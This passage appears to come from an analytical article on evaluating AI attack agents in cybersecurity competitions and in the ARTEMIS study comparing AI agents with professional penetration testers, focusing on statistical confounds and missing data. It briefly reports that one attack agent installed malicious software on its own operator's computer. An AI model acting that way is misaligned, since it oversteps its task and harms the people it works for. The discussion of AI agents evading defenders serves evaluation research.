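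Another veteran, Dan Borges, directed agents against one student team. The agents let him work on several dozen machines at once, but one installed malicious software on his own computer to see what it did. The Star doesn't report his results against that team, and a score alone wouldn't show how much was due to Borges, his agents or the students.

qweary's own group illustrates this problem with numbers. Four attackers, one of them using the swarm, earned more than 2,500 points in accepted reports against one student team. The team scored less than 1,000 points for its services. qweary estimates that this put his group around the middle of the red team. He considered the blue team one of the strongest in the competition, which would make a middling result respectable. But it would be an ordinary result if the team was also middling.

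The team finished sixth of the ten student teams, but this doesn't show how skilled it was, because the result also depended on the attackers. A strong blue team facing unusually good attackers could finish sixth, and so could an average team facing average attackers. The other teams' placings don't help either. WWU (2026) reports that Dakota State University won, ahead of the University of Virginia and Western Washington University, but these three faced other attackers, and placings don't show how large the gaps between teams were.

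Organisers could better separate the effects of attacker and defender strength by moving each group of attackers to a different blue team on the second day. Each group would then face two blue teams, and vice versa. If the moves connected all the groups in one chain, a statistical model could estimate the strength of each group and team, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The estimates would be rough with only two opponents each. The attackers would also dislike moving, because they spend the first day building access that they use on the second.

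### One attack that reached every team

The national final did include one attack that every team faced, in which the red team planted the same malicious program on all the networks and activated it later. According to qweary, services then failed almost everywhere, and only his opponents stayed up, because they had already found and removed the program. He describes the program as a colleague's work, and there is no sign that AI made it.

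This attack shows how much a trial's result can depend on the choice of defender. It would have failed in a trial against only qweary's opponents, but would apparently have succeeded against any other team.

It also shows that resistance to a single attack can be a poor measure of a blue team's overall strength. The only team to withstand the program finished sixth among the students, behind half the field, and its own attackers had already disabled six or seven of its services when the program ran.

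### ARTEMIS and its ten human rivals

A similar problem arises when a study compares an AI attacker with human attackers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each professional to spend at least ten hours on the task, and scored the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS.

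The score for each valid finding combined its technical difficulty with its severity. ARTEMIS ran in two configurations. A2, which used several companies' models, scored 95.2 points and beat nine of the ten professionals. A1, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat five.

The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, with an average of 61 and a standard deviation of 28. Because scores varied so widely, the finding that A2 "outperformed nine of ten" depends heavily on who took part. If A2 would beat 75% of all comparable professionals, it would still have a 24% chance of beating at least nine of ten recruits. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such professionals A2 would beat is about 55% to nearly 100%, and for A1 it is 19% to 81%.

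A smaller panel could have changed the conclusion. If Lin and colleagues had recruited only three of their ten professionals, chosen at random, A2 would have had a 70% chance of finishing first. A1 would have had a 1 in 12 chance of beating all three and the same chance of losing to all three.

Two details make the rankings more fragile. The only professional who beat A2 had done a lot of preparatory work before the researchers provided a machine to work from. If that professional had not had this head start, A2 might have beaten all ten. A1 got its fifth win by finishing 0.2 points ahead of the next professional, a margin smaller than the value of the smallest finding.

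The ranking also depends on the measure. This table counts how many of the ten professionals each configuration beat, leaving out ties.

| Measure | A2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 9 | 5 |
| Severity of findings | 9 | 4 |
| Technical difficulty | 8 | 6 |
| Number of valid findings | 8 | 4 |
| Share of submissions that were valid | 1 | 0 |

A client who has to check every report might care most about the last row, but criminals would care much less, because false leads would waste their time without losing them a customer's trust. In both cases, the comparison depends as much on the professionals' skill as on the agent's.

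Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests. If the ten professionals were a random sample, A2 scored between about 14 and 54 points more than the average professional would. A1's score could be anywhere from 28 points below that average to 12 points above it. These ranges leave out variation in the agents' performance, and each configuration has only one score.

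Both configurations worked on the same network, and A2 finished 42 points ahead. Recruiting ten different professionals would change how many of them each configuration beat, but not the gap between the two configurations. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the models, but repeated runs would be the best way to find out how much of it was luck.

ARTEMIS also reveals little about evading defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. Every attacker faced the same staff, so differences between defenders couldn't have favoured any one attacker. A count of the flagged actions each professional and agent caused would have been a useful first measure of how easily the staff could have caught them.

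### Results for each defender

No published results from these trials show how an AI attack agent performed against each defender. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy don't provide this data either, because those ranges had no human defenders. In early September 2026, Anthropic's red-team blog listed coverage of the 2025 competitions but nothing on the 2026 ones.

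Some of the missing data may already exist. At the Western final, Anthropic recorded how both sides used the Claude accounts it had paid for. Those logs won't be complete, because qweary and some of the students also used personal accounts. qweary had also designed his swarm to report detection rates and how quickly defenders repaired damage. The competition's scoring records could supply some of the missing data too.

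A useful release would list every attempt separately, with the attacker, the blue team, the start time, whether the attack succeeded, and when the team detected and contained it. It would also need to mark when the red-team leader ordered more or less pressure, and any access an attacker received from someone else. With nine teams, researchers could then make a first estimate of how much results varied between defenders and whether AI-assisted attackers did better against some teams than others. The student teams and the AI team would need separate analyses, because an attacker's success against 30 or 40 copies of Claude is a poor guide to success against people.
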